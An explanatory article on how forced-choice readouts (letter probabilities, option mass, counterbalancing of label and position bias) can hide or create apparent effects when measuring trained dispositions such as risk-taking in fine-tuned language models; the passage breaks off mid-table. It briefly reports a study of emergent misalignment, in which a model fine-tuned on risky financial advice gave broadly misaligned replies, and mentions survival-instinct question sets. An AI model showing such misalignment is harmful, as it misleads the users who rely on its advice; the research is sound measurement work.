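# Forced-choice measurement of trained dispositions in language models, and how the answer format can hide or create an effect

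## What is a forced-choice readout, and what is it meant to detect?

A forced-choice readout measures how a language model tends to answer by giving it a question with a fixed list of options, such as A and B or yes and no. The researcher records only which option the model picks or how much probability it gives to each. Researchers often use these readouts after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data) to test whether the training has given the model a new tendency. The usual alternative is to let the model answer in free text and have a second language model score it.

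### Next-token probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For any text it receives, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(u_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j(x)/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $u_i(x)$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature $\tau$ sharpens the distribution when it is low and flattens it when it is high. To produce a sentence, software repeatedly draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and therefore its logits. The starting model is the model before fine-tuning.

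For example, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained a taste for risky bets into four open-weight models. Their main aim was to make models cautious, and the risk-seeking versions served as a comparison. They put a short first-person description of a daring character in the prompt of a frozen copy of the model, then trained the model so that its own answers to 960 open-ended dilemmas moved towards what that copy would have written. None of the dilemmas had lettered options. The character described would take a coin flip between 100 dollars and nothing over a sure 40 dollars. Somebody who cares only about average winnings would do the same, since the flip is worth 50 dollars on average, so choosing it once doesn't show whether a model loves risk or is indifferent to it.

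### Dispositions, capabilities and knowledge

A disposition, or trait, is a tendency to answer or act in a certain way across many prompts. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model may be able to work out that the flip is worth 50 dollars, and it may store the fact that many people would take the sure money, but neither determines which option it picks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which counts risk aversion among the four propensities it measures, argues that some failures come from tendencies that distort decisions and would persist no matter how skilled the system was. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested existing models with access to dangerous tools and found that their general capability was largely unrelated to their propensity to misuse the tools.

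Disposition tests are scored differently from capability tests. On a capability test, more right answers are better. With risk, too much caution and too much daring can both be mistakes, so *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* sets a lower and an upper bound for each task. A single answer is also not enough to establish a disposition. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) defines a model's level of risk-taking as its position relative to risk neutrality, averaged over a battery of tasks, and separately checks whether the model is cautious in some domains and daring in others.

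Asking a model what it is like and offering it an actual bet test different things, even when both have two fixed answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions and then asked them about their predisposition. The models called themselves risk-seeking, but the result could have been different.

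### Ways of reading the same bet

Suppose the prompt gives the model a choice between (A) 40 dollars for certain and (B) a coin flip for 100 dollars or nothing, and tells it to reply with the letter only.

**Comparing the letters' probabilities.** The researcher runs the model once over the prompt and looks up the probabilities of A and B as the next token. Say the starting model gives A 0.60 and B 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The option mass, the total on the listed options, is then 0.90. Many researchers rescale the two figures to sum to one, here 0.67 and 0.33, and so ignore everything outside the list (option masking). The log-odds of the risky option are the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which at a temperature of 1 is simply the gap between the two logits:

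$$\log\frac{P(B \mid x)}{P(A \mid x)} = u_B(x) - u_A(x) = \log\frac{0.30}{0.60} \approx -0.69$$

Rescaling leaves this number unchanged. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used the method on pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. Their prompt ended in "I choose Option", so that a letter was the natural next token, and they added the probabilities of tokens that spell the same letter. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) also measures risk-taking from the likelihood of answer tokens, without sampling, so its results do not depend on temperature or a random seed.

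**Comparing the likelihood of the full answers.** Instead of a letter, the researcher can feed the model each complete answer, for instance "I would take the sure 40 dollars", and record the probability of every token in it given the tokens before. Adding up the logarithms would penalise long answers, since each further token lowers the total. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, therefore divide by the number of tokens. For an answer $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the average is

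$$L_M(y) = \frac{\log P_M(y_1 \mid x) + \log P_M(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log P_M(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})}{n}$$

The preference of model $M$ for the risky answer is then $S_M = L_M(y^{\text{risky}}) - L_M(y^{\text{safe}})$. Dividing by the number of tokens can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the safe answer has five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and the risky one has ten with a probability of 0.6 each. The safe answer has the higher total log-probability (−3.47 against −5.11), but the risky answer has the higher average per token (−0.51 against −0.69). *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) favours the likelihood of realistic replies over questionnaire answers because it does not depend on the model judging its own character correctly.

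**Sampling a letter.** The model writes a reply, and a program finds the letter in it. Dhoot and colleagues used this method for their bets, sampling one reply per bet at a temperature of 0.6, with 200 bets in each set. Their score was the share of each kind of choice. Sampling is often the only method available for closed models. Buchanan and Foster put each of their main portfolio questions to five closed models 20 times and estimated the probabilities from the counts.

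**Sampling a letter after written reasoning.** The prompt asks the model to think the bet through and then mark a final answer. Dhoot and colleagues used this format for questions about decision theory, and accepted a reply only if "FINAL ANSWER:" appeared exactly once, followed by a valid letter. By the time the model gives the letter, its argument is part of $x$, so a very high probability for B may only reflect that the argument already ended in B. The researcher therefore has to sample many arguments, which is much slower than a single run.

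**Scoring free text.** The model is given the situation without a list of answers and replies in its own words. Another language model, the judge, scores the reply against written criteria. Haseeb and Tahir used this method on a small model that they had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. They were testing not just for a taste for risk but for emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. They collected eight replies to each of 168 prompts from outside the training domain. Based on the judge's scores, 464 of the 1,344 replies (34.5%) were coherent and misaligned.

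These readouts can give different results. *AgentHabit* (2026) tested four models with no trait trained into them on their habits in everyday tasks. The label with the highest full-text likelihood matched the most frequent multiple-choice answer in only 33.7% of cases, and in 28.3% of cases it matched the habit the models showed most often.

### The effect as a change from the starting model

To say that fine-tuning had an effect is to compare two models. For one prompt, the effect on the log-odds is

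$$\Delta = \log\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{risky})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{safe})} - \log\frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{risky})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{safe})}$$

If training swaps the two probabilities in the example, so that B now has 0.60 and A has 0.30, the log-odds go from −0.69 to 0.69. The effect is the difference, 1.39, which is a fourfold increase in the odds of the risky option. Researchers average this over many prompts, usually with the options in both orders (counterbalancing). The same subtraction works for the other readouts. Haseeb and Tahir subtract the starting model's $S$ from the fine-tuned model's. For the financial-advice model, the result was positive on all 50 of the answer pairs they used to look for the effect, with a mean of 0.470. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, base their benchmark of judged free text, EMERGE, on the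 same comparison, because the fine-tuned model's score alone also reflects dispositions the model had before training.

The models trained by Dhoot and colleagues show how misleading such a score can be. One of their risk-averse versions of Qwen3.5-9B gave the cautious answer to 72.1% of yes/no statements about attitudes to risk, well above the 50% expected by chance, but the starting model had already scored 72.6%. The risk-seeking version of Gemma-4-12B picked the bolder option, the one with the higher average payoff, in 93.5% of medium-stakes bets, compared with 82% before training. With astronomical stakes, the starting model already did so in 96% of bets, which left almost no room for an increase, and the trained model reached 97.5%. Training had a clear effect on the same model's score for yes/no statements that express a liking for risk, which rose from 52.4% to 76.8%.

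A score without a baseline can suggest the wrong direction of change. Buchanan and Foster summarise risk aversion in a single number, $\beta$, which is higher the more a model penalises spread-out returns. All twelve ordinary models they tested scored as risk-averse. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two targets, one nearly risk-neutral and the other "more risk averse". Training towards the second target roughly halved the model's risk aversion, from 0.009 to 0.0046. Without the starting score, the positive result and the target's name could suggest that training had increased it.

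The log-odds also depend on how strongly a model responds to any difference between the options. Buchanan and Foster estimate this strength separately, and in the same fine-tune it rose about eighteenfold. Consider a choice between a portfolio that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and a riskier one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Their estimates imply log-odds of about 0.13 in favour of the riskier portfolio before training and 3.66 after it. With $\beta$ held at its old value, the stronger response alone would have raised the log-odds to 2.32. More than half of the increase for this pair therefore comes from the stronger response rather than a change in the attitude to risk.

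A change from the starting model also doesn't show that the trait in the training data caused it. Dhoot and colleagues made a control fine-tune by training the same starting model in the same way on data without the trait. This data instead gave the model the character of somebody who looks after a small town's mineral collection. On Gemma-4-12B, the control fine-tune lowered agreement with the risk-loving statements from 52.4% to 41.9%, though the character description contained nothing about risk.

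### Why researchers use forced choice

Sets of fixed-answer questions for this purpose became widely available in 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Language models wrote the questions. Some ask whether a statement is something the model would say, and others describe a short scenario with lettered choices. The original procedure reads the log-probability of the answer token. Dhoot and colleagues still use eight of these sets, but they let the model write its answer and then parse the text, so their rates are not comparable with the published ones. They treat the difference between the starting model and the trained model as the measurement. They also found that some questions in two of the sets have more than two options, contrary to the documentation. A model that always gave the first label would score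 61.9% on the questions about survival instinct.

Forced-choice readouts are attractive partly because they save time and money. A one-letter answer needs no judge, and if the model's token probabilities are available, it needs no sampling either. The saving is modest for a single model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which scores free text from models with deliberately trained quirks, reports that 200 replies take 210 seconds on one high-end graphics processor and cost about 3.70 dollars to judge. The saving grows when researchers follow a trait through training. Dhoot and colleagues tested fifteen fine-tunes of each of four models at up to ten points during training, or roughly 600 checkpoints. At 3.70 dollars per checkpoint, judging free text would have cost about 2,200 dollars for one trait.

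The better reason to use a forced-choice readout is that it gives a graded signal. Suppose training lowers the probability of the sure money (option A) from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises that of the coin flip from 0.10 to 0.40. A model that always gives its likeliest answer still answers A, but the log-odds of the coin flip rise from −2.20 to −0.41. A weak trait, or one at an early stage of training, can show up in the log-odds long before it changes any answer a user would see.

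In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) acknowledge that multiple choice is popular because it is simple, but argue that it is poorly suited to testing what models generate and to subjective questions. Although they are discussing language model evaluation in general, both criticisms apply to measuring a taste for risk, which has no correct answer and matters through what a model goes on to write or do.

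### Hidden and created effects

A forced-choice readout can hide an effect when fine-tuning has given the model the disposition but the readout shows no change, or a change in the wrong direction. It can also create an apparent effect when the readout changes even though the model's tendency outside the test has not.

It is often hard to tell which has happened. On the yes/no statements, ten of the twelve risk-averse versions of Qwen3.5-9B scored as less cautious than their starting model. On the medium-stakes bets, all twelve chose the cautious option more often than the starting model did, in 50% to 56.5% of cases compared with 45%. With 200 bets, the smaller of these gains could be chance. Still, the two fixed-answer tests gave opposite results for most of the same trained models, and neither result shows which test to believe.

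A forced-choice test can give opposite results depending on the order of the options. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to favour one animal over another and measured the log-odds between the two names in 40 question templates, each with the names in both orders. Swapping the names often reversed the sign of the result, and the study used open questions instead for its main comparison.

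## What is lost when answers outside the list are ignored?

A forced-choice readout can also hide or create an effect through the answers it leaves out, because option masking discards the option mass. Let $p_T$ be the probability of the option that expresses the trait and $p_O$ that of the other option. The option mass $M$ and the rescaled trait score $R$ are then

$$M = p_T + p_O \qquad\qquad R = \frac{p_T}{p_T + p_O}$$

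and the actual probability of the trait option is $p_T = M \times R$. Fine-tuning can change either factor, but neither the rescaled score nor the log-odds reflect a change in $M$.

Ignoring answers outside the list can mislead, as two invented examples show. In each, a researcher asks a model a two-option question before and after fine-tuning.

| | Trait option | Other option | Everything else | Option mass | Rescaled trait score |
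|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created effect, before | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Created effect, after | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 67% |
| Hidden effect, before | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Hidden effect, after | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% |

In the example of a created effect, the probability of the trait option falls to a fifteenth of its earlier value, even though the rescaled score rises from 50% to 67% and the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.69. The model now starts almost every reply with something that isn't on the list, and the score compares two answers that it hardly ever gives. The loss of option mass lowers the logarithm of $p_T$ by 3.00 and the change in the rescaled score raises it by 0.29, for a net fall of 2.71.

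To see how the score can hide an effect, suppose the options are the sure 40 dollars and the coin flip from the earlier example. After fine-tuning, the model asks for a bigger bet 80% of the time instead of choosing either option. It now gives a daring answer 90% of the time, compared with at most 55% before training, but the score stays at 50% because it counts only the listed options, which the model still chooses equally often.

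If the researcher doesn't know what the unlisted answers are, the true share of answers that express the trait could be anywhere between $p_T$ and $p_T + (1 - M)$. For the fine-tuned model in the example of a created effect, that range is 2% to 99%.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, studied models that spread their probability over several wordings of one answer, such as "bath" and "bathtub". They showed that unlisted wordings cannot change which option comes first if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two most likely options. With 0.60 on the sure money and 0.30 on the coin flip, the gap is 0.30 and only 0.10 lies outside the list, so the sure money stays ahead even if all of that 0.10 belongs to other wordings of the coin flip. After the fine-tuning that created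 an effect, the gap is 0.01 and 0.97 lies outside the list, so unlisted wordings could change which option comes first.

Option masking became a standard method for opinion surveys with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which rescaled the next-token probabilities of the answer letters. The AI companies' interfaces returned only the 64 or 100 most likely tokens, so the study assigned any missing letter an upper bound on its probability. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) still uses a version of this method with the 20 most likely tokens. If no option has a usable probability, it assigns them all the same one, so a model that always began with a sentence of its own could appear to have no preference among the options.

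Reporting an answer's probability in the full vocabulary as well as its share among the listed answers avoids the problem. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports both for "2" when measuring a model's choice between the digits 2 and 3.

### When the model answers another question

Option mass can be far lower than in the invented examples. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a case in which models with no trait trained into them were about to answer a different question from the one the researchers were scoring.

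A model first wrote a short note about a passage, then used only the note to answer a multiple-choice question about the passage. Finally, it saw the note and the question and had to forecast how many out of 100 readers with only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. The researchers read the probabilities of these five numbers at the start of the reply and rescaled them. However, the prompt quoted the reading question in full, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D.

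On 120 prompts with specially written notes, Qwen3-4B's most likely next token was an answer letter 118 times. The five numbers' combined probability, or option mass, had a median of about $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$. Rescaling still turned these probabilities into what looked like an ordinary forecast. In one case that Guo and colleagues print, the model wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line. It did make a forecast, but after the position where the researchers were reading the probabilities.

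They then tested whether the rescaled forecasts were useful by measuring the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the reader got right has a higher forecast than one it got wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 240 passages, three Qwen3 models averaged 0.49. The researchers next began the model's reply with an answer stem, "Out of 100 such readers, about", and read the token after it. With the same options and rescaling, the AUC rose to 0.62, a gain of 0.12 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.20). The forecasts were still poor, with a squared error slightly worse than always forecasting 50%.

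The stem raised the median option mass from below one half to above it on all nine models tested with this prompt. Deleting the quoted instruction to answer with a letter also restored the option mass on the Qwen3 models, to a median above 0.9998, but across four models the forecasts' AUC was then about 0.05 lower than with the stem. A high option mass shows the model is about to give one of the listed answers, but that answer may still be a poor measure of what the researcher wants to know. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly found in older models that listing the answer choices in the prompt raised the probability on them, but accuracy fell substantially for some models, including OPT 30B.

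Low option mass can also come from a minor formatting error. On Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, the most likely next token was often a space or a line break, because the prompt template left out the final space. Adding the space made a digit the most likely token on 63 of 64 prompts for Mistral. Fine-tuning that changes how a model uses spaces could therefore change the option mass without changing the model's disposition.

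### When rescaled scores still work

In another test by Guo and colleagues, rescaled scores worked well despite a tiny option mass. The test used lm-polygraph, a library for estimating how certain a language model is. One of its methods shows the model an answer it gave earlier, asks whether that answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and reads the probability of the word "True". On 500 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, three Qwen3 models nearly always began their replies with "(A" or "(B" rather than "True" or "False", so the median combined probability of those two words was at most $5.1 \times 10^{-8}$.

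The library's score, the unrescaled probability of "True", was slightly worse than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.47. Dividing that probability by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the AUC to 0.86, almost as high as the 0.87 reached by supplying an answer stem and comparing the labels (A) and (B). On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the rescaled score reached 0.66 and comparing the labels after the stem reached 0.63, a difference that could be due to chance.

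Here option masking removed a source of error. The probability of "True" is the product of $M$ and $R$, and one can be higher when the other is lower. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B's correct answers tended to have a lower $M$ than its wrong ones, but $R$ alone ranked them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.67. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens can still reflect the model's judgement when both tokens are very unlikely. Guo and colleagues found the same with the reading questions. In one test, letters with a space in front had a median probability of around $10^{-11}$ or less, because the model was about to write the letter without a space. The most likely letter was still the same with or without the space in 96.25% of cases.

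A low option mass is therefore a reason to look at what the model writes when it can answer freely, but it does not prove the score wrong. Guo and colleagues use a median option mass of one half as the threshold for concern, then check the score against what it is meant to predict. That check is possible with quiz questions because they have correct answers. To check a score for risk preference, a researcher would have to compare it with free text or with behaviour in other tasks. Measuring option mass only in the starting model isn't enough, since fine-tuning may have changed it.

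### Options that share a first token

Reading only the first token works only if each option begins with a different token. "I would take the sure money" and "I would flip the coin" both start with "I", so their first-token probabilities are identical whichever option the model prefers.

A shared first token can be harder to spot when it involves spaces and brackets. Guo and colleagues checked the vocabularies of eleven models. With a leading space, the labels "(A)" and "(B)" shared a first token on all eleven, while "yes" and "no" shared one on none. They also tested the prompt from G-Eval, a published method in which a language model rates summaries from 1 to 5. Adding a space before each rating raised the option mass on Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.99, but all five ratings then began with the same space token, so every summary got the same score. If a program counts a shared token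 once for each option, the computed option mass can exceed one. In one of their tests it was 4.985, when the true value was 0.997.

Researchers can put the text the options share in the prompt and read the next token, or they can score each option in full. Full scoring needs care when one option is the beginning of another. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has models give totals from 0 to 24. It sets out a rule that multiplies the probability of "1" by the probability that no further digit follows, so that the start of "12" doesn't count towards "1".

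The same study adds up the probabilities of different tokens for one option, such as a label with and without a leading space. It points out that the option with the highest total can differ from the answer the model would write. For example, an option with two tokens at 0.25 each beats an option with a single token at 0.40, but a model that always writes its most likely token would write the second option.

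### First-token scores and written answers

Even if the options are easy to tell apart, the letter a model is most likely to start its reply with may not match the answer it goes on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *My Answer is C*, using six chat models and 414 survey questions about public issues. They compared the most likely option at the first token with the choice in the full reply, which they extracted with a trained classifier. The two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat. Larger models in the same family had fewer mismatches, down to 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained some of the mismatches, but a considerable share had other causes.

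When the prompt included a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C as Llama2-70b-Chat's answer about 85% of the time. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. Anyone who relied on the first token would have recorded a strong preference for C that came from the sample question.

Averages can hide most of this disagreement. On MMLU, Llama2-7b-Chat's first-token and written choices differed on 51.4% of questions, but their accuracies differed by only about six percentage points (34.9% and 41.0%). Two ways of measuring a disposition could likewise give similar averages while disagreeing on half the prompts.

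*Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), found that the first-token answer and the written answer disagreed on between 10.2% (Mistral-7b) and 56.8% (Gemma-7b) of MMLU questions. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its answer letter was the third token. Reading the third token made the results only slightly more consistent. For every model except Mistral, the written answers changed less than the first-token answers when the researchers reordered the options or added typing errors to the question.

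These are old models, and newer ones can do much better with the right prompt and tokens. In Guo and colleagues' reading task, three Qwen3 models named a letter in 719 replies, and the most likely letter token without a leading space matched the written letter in every one. Reasoning models bring a different problem, because a letter probability at the first token is measured before the model has reasoned. When the researchers left reasoning mode on in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the most likely first token on all 64 test prompts was the marker that opens the model's reasoning.

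Fine-tuning can also make option letters useless as a readout, even when the model can tell the answers apart. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a separate version of Qwen3-0.6B for each of 150 people, using the web pages that person had visited. They wanted to give each model the person's knowledge rather than a disposition, and they trained on running text instead of questions and answers. On a set of control questions with four options, the fine-tuned models scored at chance when read by option letter. When the researchers scored the wording of the options instead, the same models got 70% to 72% right, compared with 50% for the starting model.

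Scoring answers by the probability of their wording can also create an effect. Wigbels and colleagues measured how often a fine-tuned model's top answer matched the corresponding person's answer. When they scored each option by its average log-probability per token, the match rate rose by five percentage points after training. The gain disappeared when they also subtracted the option's log-probability after a neutral prompt. They concluded that the apparent improvement came from a preference for generic wordings.

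### When no listed option fits

The researcher also excludes answers by choosing which options to offer. This has a different effect from discarding probability afterwards, because the list is part of the prompt. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) compared the two in models that return a probability for every choice on a list. It took questions with several correct choices, removed the most likely correct choice and asked again with the shortened list. For the model Jev on HotpotQA, rescaling the original probabilities predicted an average of 0.80 for the next correct choice, but the model gave it 0.67. For GPT-6 Luna Decisions on the ECtHR dataset, the prediction was 0.59 and the model gave 0.68. The score for a trained favourite animal may therefore depend on which other animals are on the list.

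If none of the options is right, models often choose one anyway. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) took exam questions that a model had answered correctly with the options in every order, then asked the model about each option separately. Llama 3 70B accepted almost all of the right answers but rejected only 37% to 44% of the wrong ones. Its choice from the list showed which answer it ranked highest, but not that it would also accept others. When no option was correct and the prompt allowed the reply "no answer", GPT-4o gave that reply only about 60% of the time, which was still better than the other models.

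Recent models still choose an option when none is valid. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions. They told nine models to abstain if no option was valid and announced a penalty for a wrong choice. The models still chose an invalid option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases, including 11.6% for GPT-5 and 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was still 19.4% on questions it had answered correctly every time with the full list, so lack of knowledge was not the main reason.

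On questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash had consistently solved, it picked an invalid option 31.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and 9.1% of the time when the prompt also said that there might be no valid option. Changing the announced penalty from half a point to two points had little effect.

These studies show that a model's choice of an option is weak evidence that the model endorses it. If both options in a test of risk attitudes are unlike anything the model would say, it will usually still pick one. The studies use ordinary models and questions with correct answers, so they do not show how often a model with a trained trait would choose an option it would never give in free text.

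### Adding "none of the above" or a neutral option

Adding "none of the above" does not solve the problem, because models choose it too rarely. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions. Accuracy dropped by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, but changed little when it replaced a wrong one. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same asymmetry in problems where a model has to select an item. None of its four models chose "none of the above" when a solution existed. When there was no solution, three of them chose it in 56% to 61% of cases, and a Claude 4.5 model chose it in 3%.

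Adding an option can also change which of the existing options a model picks. *Look at the Text* added "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to the list. For the Llama 2 and Gemma models, this changed a large share of first-token answers, nearly 70% in the worst case. The added options never received more than 14.2% of the answers, so most of the changes in the worst case were from one original option to another. The models' written answers changed less.

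With questions about values and preferences, a neutral option can determine whether a model appears to have a preference at all. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 ordinary models for their preferences and allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers. Depending on the model, 48.2% to 100% of the answers were neutral. A list of two options would have turned all of these into preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in different countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the model consistently rated them as equal. Without the midpoint, its answers produced a ranking of countries.

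Evidence from tests of social bias, however, suggests that little is lost. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Skip" to questions with the options "Yes" and "No". This rarely changed the measured preference by more than five percentage points. When the models gave a definite answer, they favoured the same side to about the same degree as in the forced choice. How often a model skipped questions also poorly predicted how biased its other answers were.

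These findings are compatible because how often a model takes a side is a separate measure from which side it takes when it does. The bias study found that models' preference between sides stayed about the same when "Skip" was available. But if nearly all answers are neutral, as with some models in *Mind the Gap*, a preference among the few that remain is weak evidence of how the model usually answers.

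Fine-tuning could change how often a model takes a side without changing how often it picks the risky side when it does. Suppose the starting model takes a side in 10% of its answers and the fine-tuned model in 60%, and both choose the risky side in 70% of those answers. The share of all answers that favour risk rises from 7% to 42%. If forced choices followed the same 70/30 split, a two-option test would give 70% for both models and miss the change.

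Even when the list includes a neutral option, a model may start choosing it more or less often for reasons unrelated to the trait being measured. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to handle "none of the above" by showing it pairs of right and wrong answers. When "none of the above" was the correct answer, the model got 57.7% of questions right, compared with 28.5% for a version trained on questions without the option. When it was a wrong answer, the model got 54.7% right, compared with 64.1% for the other version, which suggests that the model had also started choosing it too often.

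## Does counterbalancing remove the bias towards a letter or a position?

Even when every likely answer is on the list, a model may pick an option for reasons unrelated to its content. It may favour the letter A whatever it stands for (label bias), or the option that comes first (position bias). The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means presenting the options in both orders and averaging the results. This cancels the bias exactly under some conditions, but the most common way of averaging can hide most of a trait, or make a trait appear to grow when only the bias has changed.

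The problem affects tests of dispositions as well as exams. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models a questionnaire with 60 statements for each of five personality traits. They then reversed the answer scale, so that (A) meant "very inaccurate" instead of "very accurate". The models' scores depended on the direction of the scale, although earlier studies had found that people's scores do not depend on it. The reversals in the animal-preference study show that the problem also affects models with a trained trait.

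### Separating label bias from position bias

In an ordinary prompt, A comes first and B second. If the researcher swaps only the option texts, the trait option changes both its letter and its position, so the result shows only the combined bias. The researcher has to swap the letters while keeping the texts in place to isolate label bias, and reverse the order while keeping each text with its letter to isolate position bias. Combining each letter with each position for the trait option gives four layouts.

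Let $t$ be the log-odds of the trait option without any bias, $\ell$ the amount that the letter A adds to an option's log-odds, and $p$ the amount that first place adds. The letter B and second place subtract the same amounts. If these effects simply add up, the four layouts give:

| Layout | First line | Second line | Log-odds of the trait option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. trait option | B. other option | $t + \ell + p$ |
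| 2 | A. other option | B. trait option | $t - \ell - p$ |
| 3 | B. trait option | A. other option | $t - \ell + p$ |
| 4 | B. other option | A. trait option | $t + \ell - p$ |

Ordinary counterbalancing uses layouts 1 and 2. Half the difference between them is $\ell + p$, which can be close to zero when both biases are large but point in opposite directions. Half the difference between layouts 1 and 3 is the label bias, and half the difference between layouts 1 and 4 is the position bias.

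Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, made an early attempt to separate letter bias from position bias. They tested 20 models on exam questions with known answers. Moving every right answer to A raised the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter Llama model from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. To find the cause, they measured bias as the standard deviation of four accuracy rates, one each for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C and D. For GPT-3.5-turbo on the MMLU exam questions, this was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that B could appear in any position, reduced it only to 5.1, while removing the letters and having the model write out its choice reduced it to 1.0.

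Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was a main cause and that position bias was less regular. For two of the Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of the three question sets, which suggests that the label and position biases had partly offset each other.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, used all four layouts on questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey. Label bias was more common than position bias, and small models in particular favoured A. The researchers suspected this was because "A" often starts an English sentence. When they replaced the label B with I, which starts sentences even more often, the small models favoured I. Using letters with similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, reduced label bias somewhat, but position bias became substantially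 stronger, so changing the letters is not enough to make a test neutral.

In newer work, the relative strength of the letter and position biases depends on the task. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trained models to give consistent answers when letters and positions change together, then tested each change separately. On JudgeBench, where a model compares two responses, 79.0% of answers stayed the same when only the letters changed, and 45.5% when only the order changed. On PreferenceBench, another set of comparisons, consistency was 87.2% under the combined change used in training, 62.8% when only the letters changed and 66.9% when only the order changed. Opposing letter and position biases would produce this pattern, so a model can pass the ordinary counterbalancing test and still have both biases.

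Many tests still measure only the combined bias towards a letter and a position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tests Qwen3 and other models by moving the right answer from (A) to (D) while keeping the labels in alphabetical order, so a preference for the first position would look the same as a preference for the letter A.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, instead give every option the same label, ask the model to answer with the option's full text, and use a sentence-similarity model to match the reply to an option. This cut the variance in accuracy across answer orders by about two thirds, with little loss of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues had found that removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, but when they had access to a model's probabilities, they compared the likelihoods of the options instead of having the model write an answer. Identical labels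 rule out a preference for a letter, but a preference for a position is still possible because the options have to appear in some order.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

With ordinary counterbalancing, the two biases can be combined into one number, $b = \ell + p$. The log-odds of the trait option are then $t + b$ in one order and $t - b$ in the other. Their average is $t$, so the bias cancels. The probabilities do not average in the same way, because the formula that turns log-odds into probabilities is curved:

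$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t \pm b)}}$$

Suppose a model has a mild trait, $t = 0.5$, and a strong bias towards A, $b = 4$. When the trait option is A, its log-odds are 4.5 and its probability is 98.9%. When the trait option is B, its log-odds are −3.5 and its probability is 2.9%. The mean probability is 51%, which looks like indifference. The mean log-odds are 0.5, which corresponds to 62%, the probability the model would give without any bias.

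A comparison between a starting model and a fine-tuned model can go wrong in several ways, as these invented cases show:

| Case | $t$ before and after | $b$ before and after | Mean probability | Probability from mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
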